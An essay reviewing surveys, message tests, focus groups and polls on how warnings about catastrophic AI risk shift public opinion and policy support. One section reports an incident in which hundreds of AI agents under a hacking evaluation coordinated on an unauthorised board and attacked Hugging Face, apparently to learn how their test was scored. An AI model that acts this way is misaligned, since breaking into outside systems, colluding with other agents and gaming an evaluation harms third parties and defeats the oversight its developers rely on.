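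Individual answers were often hard to explain. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 26% to zero. Answers also varied with the response format. People who chose from buttons marked with ranges gave lower probabilities than people who typed a number, and people who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Most people have probably never needed to estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, so their estimates can easily change for no particular reason.

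Counterarguments had a clearer effect. In the first round, the researchers printed them under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates tended to rise. The first round was very small, but its result should worry anyone who tests a warning without counterarguments, because newspaper readers will soon come across someone like Andrew Ng arguing that the danger is exaggerated.

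The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, including one about catastrophic tools. Arguments that described AI as a second species or as a competent agent with the wrong goals came next. This is roughly what you would expect if people find it easier to extend an existing belief about dangerous technology than to accept a new one about machines with goals. But the results may be too noisy to support any conclusion. With eleven arguments and 500 people, only about 45 people read each one, which is far too few to separate arguments ranked next to each other.

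The appeal to expert opinion did worst of all, although campaigners rely on it constantly. A reader of the survey suggested an explanation. The argument cited experts as giving human extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but the typical respondent had already said 11%, so someone who trusted the experts would lower their estimate. If this is right, campaigners who quote a 5% figure will reassure people who had guessed higher, even though a 5% chance of extinction is appalling.

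### Studies without a comparison group

Several other studies report larger effects, but none of them includes people who didn't see a warning.

*Paper Summary*, a 2023 post by Existential Risk Observatory, describes surveys of 500 Americans and Dutch people who read a news article or watched a video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears or a compilation of Elon Musk's warnings. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did.

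The organisation also reports that awareness increased in 40% of people on average, but its way of counting almost guarantees an increase. It asked people to list events that could cause human extinction, both before and after they saw an article or video. It counted a success whenever someone ranked AI higher the second time or mentioned it for the first time, and subtracted nothing when someone ranked AI lower. Under a similar rule, AI Impacts could have reported that its arguments worked on 20% of people and ignored the 15% who became less worried. More than 90% of people did not mention AI or robots the first time. After watching a video called "LAST WARNING", many would think of AI when asked again, whether or not the video had convinced them.

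The study also found that support for military involvement in developing AI did not rise after people saw the articles and videos. This is some evidence against the fear that alarming people about AI encourages an arms race. But the coverage did not necessarily present AI as a weapon that a country must have before its rivals, so the finding gives only limited reassurance about comparing AI to the atomic bomb.

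The second study surveyed people before and after a public event. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke in a Harvard lecture hall about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys.

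These people were asked to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 50.5% beforehand and 56.9% afterwards. Twenty-nine raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The change was greatest among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, of whom 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the 10 who described themselves as experts, nobody became more worried and 2 became less worried.

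An audience that starts at 50% is very unusual. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, without the assumption about companies, the median answer was 5%. People who attend a talk by the author of a book with that title probably expect to find him persuasive. About 180 people came, so roughly half are missing from the results, including 40 who answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the average would be too high. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and say that people may have felt social pressure to report more concern after the talk, although the survey was anonymous.

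They report that the data are 3,734 times more likely under their best-fitting hypothesis, in which 83% of people who change their minds move upwards, than if movements up and down were equally common. This ratio resembles a Bayes factor but is more generous, because the 83% comes from the same data. Giving equal weight in advance to every percentage from 0 to 100 would reduce the ratio to about 590. That is still strong evidence that opinions in the room moved, but it doesn't show whether the talk, the discussion or the company of 180 worried people moved them.

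The difference between newcomers and experts is the study's most useful result, because pressure to please the speaker should have affected both groups. But newcomers may be more willing to defer to a speaker, and ten experts are too few to conclude much from. Campaigners might reasonably try talks on people who haven't heard the argument before, but they should choose an audience that didn't come because of the subject.

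Wilson's pilot study is weaker still, because he did not measure anyone's views beforehand. He gave one of four short texts to each of 100 people, 20 of them his friends and family, and then asked whether reading it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. They spent about three minutes on the survey, and 79% said they were more concerned.

This method relies on readers to judge how their own concern changed. To answer accurately, they have to remember how worried they were before reading, compare that with how they feel now, and ignore the obvious hint that the text was supposed to change their minds. Wilson offered three answers for "more concerned" (slightly, moderately or much) and only one for "less", which makes an increase look like the expected answer. Someone who was already worried and enjoyed the article might tick "slightly more concerned" out of politeness.

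Wilson compared the four texts with one another, which random assignment makes a valid comparison. A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest, and an explanation of how AI pursues goals literally scored lowest. As he says, differences this large could easily arise by chance with 25 people per text. His text on expert opinion came second, whereas AI Impacts found that an appeal to experts did worst. Both results could be noise. But someone could also learn that experts put the risk at 5%, lower her own estimate from 11%, and honestly report being more concerned because she hadn't known that experts worried about it at all.

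### Killer robots and the arms race

None of these studies isolates the effect of calling AI a weapon. Political scientists came closer in the 2010s, when they studied public attitudes to autonomous weapons, which campaigners called "killer robots". Opponents accused the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten people.

In an early survey, Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that people were as willing to support a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" as "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that people feared the weapons and not the name, although the name seemed to attract journalists.

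She and her colleague Kevin Young ran a larger experiment, described on the political-science site Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans which popular films and television series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had the films freshly in mind. Neither the films nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on the public as a whole.

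People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had just answered the questions about films. But the experiment didn't control how much science fiction people had watched over the years, so heavy viewers may differ from other people in many ways. Drezner cites Carpenter and Young for the idea that fictional images prime an audience to see events in a particular way, but their experiment found this only among devoted fans. Campaigners argue about whether to mention *The Terminator*, and the result suggests that a brief reference may have a smaller effect, good or bad, than either side expects.

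Another political scientist, Michael Horowitz, found that context mattered more than a label. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), he reports that public support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. Carpenter objected, in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), that all his scenarios favoured the weapons. She argued that people would presumably have become more hostile if he had described weapons that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians. She thought the best measure of public opinion was a plain question with no scenario.

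Carpenter and Horowitz were partly answering different questions. Carpenter wanted to know what the public thinks, which is hard to learn from a leading scenario. Horowitz wanted to know how opinion might change once politicians start arguing, and politicians do use leading scenarios. His result gives some support to the objection that comparing AI to a weapon encourages an arms race. However, he asked about battlefield weapons, and people may react differently to AI that could also threaten its owners.

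In 2019 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an experiment on the language of an arms race between the United States and China. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all participants first read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning. Each then read a nationalist article, one on the risks of an arms race, one on humanity's common interests, or nothing more. They then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race.

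Many people apparently saw no conflict between building military AI and cooperating to avoid a race. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of only −0.05 between support for the two policies, where −1 would mean that everyone treated them as opposites and 0 would mean no relationship. Even among people who had read about the risks of a race, the correlation was only −0.12. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race has to explain the trade-off between the policies. Readers of an op-ed that calls AI an arms race may therefore not infer that their own country should slow down.

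The experiment can't show the effect of the words "arms race" alone, because even the people who read no article had seen them in the introduction. It also took place years before most people had used a chatbot, as did a smaller test in the same survey. People in that test said whether "AI", "robots" or both need careful management, and the wording made no difference to their answers.

Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen as evidence that stressing risks can change how Americans see AI. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot in which 42 well-informed people considered a scenario about a national conflict driven by AI. The average estimate of the chance that the United States and China would agree to a lasting pause was 13% without the scenario and 19% with it. This gives some support to the idea that a vivid crisis makes cooperation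 seem possible, but the sample was very small, and believing that governments will cooperate is different from wanting them to.

A direct test of the nuclear comparison would use several versions of the physicist's op-ed with the same facts, length and request to call a senator. One version would compare AI to an atomic bomb, another would compare it to an unsafe medicine, and a third would make no comparison. The researcher would then ask readers what they feared, whether they wanted their own country to slow down or speed up, and whether they would call.

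Such a test would need a lot of people. Hoes and Gilardi's five headlines moved opinion by about a quarter of a point compared with showing no headlines, and swapping one comparison for another in the same article would probably do less. If answers typically vary by about one point from person to person, a researcher would need around 1,600 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a point. With 100 readers per version, the test would usually miss a difference that small, and any apparent lead might well be due to luck.

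## Which messages people prefer, and what polls show

Campaigners who can't afford an experiment with thousands of readers often ask people which of several messages they prefer. Trippenbach and colleagues did this with 1,063 Americans from online survey panels on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

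The researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of a few messages. Each person answered 15 questions, each with four messages chosen at random.

### From picks to a score

The 1,063 people answered 15,945 questions in total. Each question showed four messages, for a total of 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 per message. A typical person saw the same message three or four times, usually against different alternatives.

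The simplest way to score a message from these picks is to take the number of times people called it the most compelling, subtract the number of times they called it the least compelling, and divide by the number of times it was shown. Suppose a message about lost jobs was shown 3,540 times, and people called it the most compelling 1,240 times and the least compelling 530 times. Its score would be (1,240 − 530) ÷ 3,540, or about 0.20. If people picked at random, they would call each message the most compelling a quarter of the time and the least compelling equally often, for a score of zero.

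MaxDiff is useful because it makes people choose between messages. When people rate messages from 1 to 5 instead, many give nearly everything a 4, and the researcher learns very little. The scores are also fairly precise because the messages were shown so many times. Chance alone would rarely move a score by more than about 0.05, even if we cautiously assume that seeing a message three times yields no more information from a person than seeing it once.

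That precision applies to the 18 messages and not to the six themes, because only three messages represent each theme. For example, mental health scored poorly mainly because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero, which is exactly middling. Different messages might have changed the other themes' scores as well.

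### Jobs first, extinction last

Messages about jobs ranked highest, and those about children also did well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling.

| Theme | Overall result | Who responded most |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People over 65 with adult children |
| Children | High, with little difference between the three messages | Women, and people over 65 with adult children |
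| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Mental health | Low, largely because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Inequality | Low | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". But their results show that two themes performed worse among the youngest adults, and one did among some other groups.

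The result for weapons of mass destruction fits the idea that people who already worry about security will listen to a warning about misuse. It doesn't show that comparing AI to a nuclear weapon works, because the test didn't measure that comparison against another one with the same facts. Trippenbach and colleagues also suspect that world events raised the theme's score.

They also compared message styles, which mattered less than the theme. In messages about jobs and children, plainly stating the risk did better than saying that most people agree, pointing to what others are doing, or telling an emotional story.

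### Why a ranking can't show persuasion

Every MaxDiff question produces one winner and one loser, so the 18 scores always average zero. They rank the messages against each other but don't measure whether any of them would prompt people to act.

People may also prefer a message because it says what they already think. Someone who is already worried about their job will probably pick the message about jobs. A message about extinction could be less popular and still change more minds, because fewer people start out believing it. In the AI Impacts survey, for instance, the dummy argument about music was much better at seeming compelling than at raising people's estimates of the danger.

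Participants in the test also didn't have to sign anything or call anyone. This matters most for jobs, the winning theme. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message about jobs may therefore be the most compelling of the 18 and still lead people to retrain rather than protest.

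Trippenbach and colleagues also have a stake in the result, because they recommend campaigning on the two themes that won. Their survey of five countries had already pointed to those themes in June. They kept the messages similar in length, which removes one possible source of bias, but people who expect a theme to lose may unintentionally write weaker messages for it. The test would be fairer if supporters of each theme wrote its messages.

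### The dial tests

Focus groups let researchers hear why a message fails. In a dial test, participants also rate the message moment by moment, so researchers can see at which sentence the ratings fell. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

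The script started with problems people already recognised, such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved on to catastrophic risks and ended with six measures the government could take:

- have the Department of Energy test AI systems for risks;
- make companies report worrying incidents;
- require a "kill switch" for use in a crisis;
- tighten controls on exports of AI chips;
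- let states pass safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- give citizens more say over data centres.

In July, participants supported these measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only tests and incident reports may therefore not need to mention extinction. But none of the six measures would stop anyone from building superintelligence, so a campaigner who wants a ban still has to make the argument about extinction.

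The July script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this appeal to authority fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August round, Engagious removed the three executives and described how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Both conservatives and liberals now took the future dangers more seriously, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

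### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI found that a large group of its AI agents had probably carried out the attack, between 11 and 13 July, and moved to contain them. OpenAI described the incident in August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

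The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR judged that the main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

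The attack fell far short of extinction, and OpenAI regained control, so it doesn't show that a more capable system would escape permanently.

### How much the August result is worth

The August and July groups had different participants, and the story about Hugging Face was not the only change to the script. The July script included the claim that AI was making people dumber, which failed because participants didn't think it was making *them* dumber. In August this was replaced with the claim that AI was dehumanising, which did much better. The new script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Either change could have made participants more receptive before they heard about the attack.

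Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, publish their dial scores or say who paid for the work. If each group had ten members, the finding about conservative men would be based on ten people in July and another ten in August. Participants also heard one another's reactions, and one horrified person can easily influence the others.

The result is still plausible, because the script told doubters about something that had already happened. A script written now might work better, because it could include METR's count of 700 agents. METR and OpenAI published their findings on 26 August, six days after the last group met, so no participant could have heard that figure.

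Seth Herd defended MIRI's film by arguing that an advertisement could remind viewers of an attack they had heard about in the news. That defence looks weaker after these tests, because most participants needed the attack explained to them a month after Hugging Face disclosed it. More of the film's viewers may have known about it by November, after two more months of coverage.

Many of the August participants mentioned films and television programmes, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. They had just heard about a real case and seem to have used these stories to make sense of it. They were not dismissing the danger. This supports mentioning science fiction after the evidence, when readers have a fact to compare it with.

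Conservatives in the groups accepted specific measures more easily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government could enforce its rules, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men objected that China would not be bound by American rules, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. Their support is encouraging for MIRI, although nobody asked them to weigh an agreement against its drawbacks.

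### Who is believed

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot.

But people can distrust an executive and still think his warnings are sincere. Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the products look powerful.

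Both reactions make sense. A chief executive who says his product might kill everyone seems to be speaking against his own interest, which is normally a reason to believe him. But the warning may also attract buyers who want the most powerful product available, and voters may suspect that he wants rules only large companies can afford to follow. Even readers who consider him sincere may think he is wrong.

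The evidence on scientists as messengers is indirect. Trippenbach and colleagues found that appeals to consensus did worse than plain statements of risk. The argument from expert opinion came last in the AI Impacts survey, though a similar text did well in Noah Wilson's pilot. These tests varied the message, and none attributed the same words to both a scientist and someone else, so they can't show how much a scientist's name adds.

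In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who took their own lives after long conversations with chatbots. As a parent, Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, can speak about chatbots and children with an authority that no executive has. But that doesn't make her an expert on superintelligence, and a campaign that used her to argue for a ban would be asking readers to trust her on a different question.

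Ordinary people may be more persuasive than their lack of expertise suggests. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s which found that voters were influenced mainly by talking to respected people in their own communities. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who can picture self-driving trucks on the motorway all day and night. Other drivers might listen to him sooner than to Amodei. However, the old research is about elections, and Theusch, who said "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," doesn't sound like a campaigner.

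A researcher could test these messengers by giving everyone the same short warning, signed by an executive, a computer scientist, a bereaved parent or a truck driver. Half the readers of each version would also get the story of Hugging Face. This would separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the story, since the dial tests changed both at the same time.

### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

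In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the one-sentence statement on extinction, and 59% agreed with it while 26% disagreed. The researchers then put it to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed, which comes to roughly 330 people. The researchers sorted their reasons into themes, and one answer could fall under several:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
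|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it isn't conscious | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many people in the largest group objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others thought pandemics or climate change were more urgent. Younger people who disagreed gave this kind of reason more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%).

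These answers suggest that when a message compares AI to nuclear war, some readers will argue about whether AI is as bad as a bomb instead of thinking about AI. But Rethink Priorities points out that a person can reject the comparison and still consider AI a serious problem, so the comments don't prove that the comparison made anyone less worried. Finding that out would require also testing a version of the statement without the comparison.

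The "not yet" answers are less convincing now. One person argued in 2023 that AI couldn't be close to dangerous because Siri, Apple's phone assistant, struggled to take down a text message. A writer can now reply with the attack on Hugging Face. An op-ed can also answer, in a paragraph, the people who thought AI would always be under human control or asked why nobody could just switch it off. It is harder to answer someone who agrees that AI is dangerous but would still rather spend the money on the climate.

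The 59% figure probably also overstates support a little. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements, especially ones they have never thought about, and it is easy to call something a global priority without having to say what should rank below it.

### Worry without priority

When people have to rank their problems, they put AI low on the list, as they did in the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries. Yet 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one more thing that makes life less secure, rather than as a separate problem.

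National averages don't show which people a campaign would most want to find. The Seismic researchers used answers to 15 questions about values and technology to sort the public into 20 groups, then looked for those that were worried about AI and politically active. One group, which they call "World Guardians", is fairly affluent, socially progressive and likely to vote and sign petitions. Six in ten of its members think AI has too little regulation. Members of another, "Tech-Positive Urbanites", use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues estimate that the two groups include about 51 million people across the five countries. The exact figure depends on how the researchers defined the groups, and people who often sign petitions may still not sign one about AI.

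A more recent poll clearly shows the gap between worry and priority. Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and didn't put AI in their top two.

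That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues. People who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than everyone else to rank AI that highly. Roughly 7% of them did (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). These figures are rough because the published percentages are rounded.

This may be because some voters expect the end to be centuries away, while others, like Theusch, think they can't do anything about it. Some may also have ticked "likely" without much thought. Advocates are counting on people who believe AI could kill everyone to move it up their list, but persuading more people of the danger may not by itself have that effect.

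### A summer of incidents, an autumn of polls

In the Politico poll, 17% of Americans considered it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The headlines about a majority came from adding these three groups, which total 63%. That total includes both people who expect extinction and people who might put the chance at a few per cent, since "moderate" has no fixed meaning.

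A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This isn't evidence of a rise from 63%, because people can be very concerned about something they consider unlikely, as parents are about kidnappers.

And some of these people may not have been thinking of superintelligence. In an October 2025 YouGov survey described by Android Central, 61% of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Someone who believes this can still fear that people will use AI to destroy humanity.

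When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents doing harm on their own. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 18 September 2026) also found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own, and that even more worried about people using them to do harm.

The lead for misuse helps explain why writers keep describing terrorists, but it isn't enough reason to drop loss of control. Quinnipiac's question made people choose, so the 33% for loss of control leaves out everyone who fears both but fears misuse slightly more. In the dial tests, the story that convinced doubters was about agents acting without direction from a human attacker.

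### Pause, slow down or carry on

Polls about the pace of AI seem to contradict one another until you compare the choices that pollsters offered:

- For Politico, Public First asked people to choose between pausing AI because it is already "good enough" and continuing because more advanced AI could bring large benefits. A pause won by 48% to 31%, and Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) adds that 22% didn't know.
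- Quinnipiac offered four choices. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. According to Sada Elbalad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report on the poll, 14% wanted the current pace and 5% a faster one.
- AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), from 8 October, is about how people judge the pace so far. The Los Angeles Times gives the figures: 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

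Support for stopping was 18 points lower (30% rather than 48%) in the poll that also offered a slowdown. The extra choice probably explains much of the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the polls used different wording and surveyed different people. Campaigners for a pause will quote the higher figure and companies the lower one. The safest reading is that about three quarters of Americans want AI to go more slowly, and that most of them would accept less than a halt.

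Safety standards are more popular than either. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent standards even if this slows development. At the same time, Sada Elbalad reports that 69% thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment years earlier, people similarly supported both military AI and cooperation with China. A poll that asks about each goal separately doesn't show which one voters would give up.

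Democrats and Republicans agree more about the danger of AI than about what to do about it. Among both Harris voters and Trump voters, 17% considered it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. But 58% of Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and some of his supporters may be following him. Even so, slightly more of his voters wanted a pause (44%) than wanted development to continue (40%).

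### The November elections

Just before the midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. The survey defined superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Given that definition, 58% of respondents opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

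These voters had probably never discussed superintelligence with anyone, so their opinions may be easy to change. Still, even without reading an 800-word article, most of them doubted that people would stay in charge. Many readers may find it harder to believe that anyone can build superintelligence than that people would lose control of it.

In the 2026 elections, AI mattered to voters mostly because of data centres that might be built near them. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one in their own community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, had made them a central part of his campaign.

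Comparing the "more than half" in the exit poll with the 6% in Jain's poll doesn't show that AI became a top issue in five months. Jain's figure counts people who put AI ahead of nearly everything else, while the exit poll named data centres, which reminds people of them. CBS News also reports that data centres were not the most important issue. And people can oppose a data centre because of its effects on the environment and local resources, without thinking about losing control of AI.

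However, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed data centres in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. The Steinhausers may therefore be right that local opponents are worth talking to about superintelligence, though the exit poll can't show how many would listen.

### Whether advocacy moved opinion

Americans' opinion of AI has worsened. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults.

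Most of this happened too early for the best-known warnings of 2026 to have caused it. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements began in February, only weeks before the March poll. The attack on Hugging Face came in July and Amodei's essay in September. Quinnipiac asked about harm in daily life again after all of these, and the result was 53%, almost the same as in March.

The summer's events don't seem to have made people more negative about AI in their daily lives, but they may have affected other beliefs. Someone can become much more afraid of extinction and still find a chatbot useful for recipes. Detecting that change would require polls that asked the same question about extinction before July, and the Politico and Quinnipiac figures on extinction come only from September.

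Trippenbach and colleagues used Google search data to look for the effect of earlier warnings. The 2023 statement on extinction produced a small peak in searches for "AI extinction", but searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when they rose as newspapers reported on Adam Raine's death. This suggests that one family's story did more to interest people in regulation than a statement by hundreds of experts. But searches don't measure people's opinions, and advocates helped the story reach the newspapers, because his death led to a lawsuit.

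The same problem makes the polls of 2026 hard to interpret, because the attack on Hugging Face and the executives' warnings came within about two months of each other. Public First began its interviews for Politico the day after Amodei's essay. Campaigners used each event in their own messages, and journalists asked them for comment, so a poll taken afterwards can measure only the combined effect of the events, the messages and the coverage.

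Better data would require planning ahead. A pollster could ask the same question in the same words every week, then compare people who answered just before an unexpected incident or warning with those who answered just after. She would need to check that the two groups were otherwise alike, since people who answer a survey on the first day often differ from those who need three reminders. Surveying the same people each time would be better still, because she could see who had changed their mind and whether they had heard the news.

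Campaigners could test their advertising with a proper experiment. The Future of Life Institute could have run its $8 million campaign in a randomly chosen half of the country's television markets. News about Hugging Face or Amodei would have reached both halves, so any later difference between them would be due to the advertisements or to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points, the institute would have had to survey about 4,400 people in each half, more than four times as many in total as Politico's poll. In practice it would have needed more, because people in the same city tend to see the same news and think alike.
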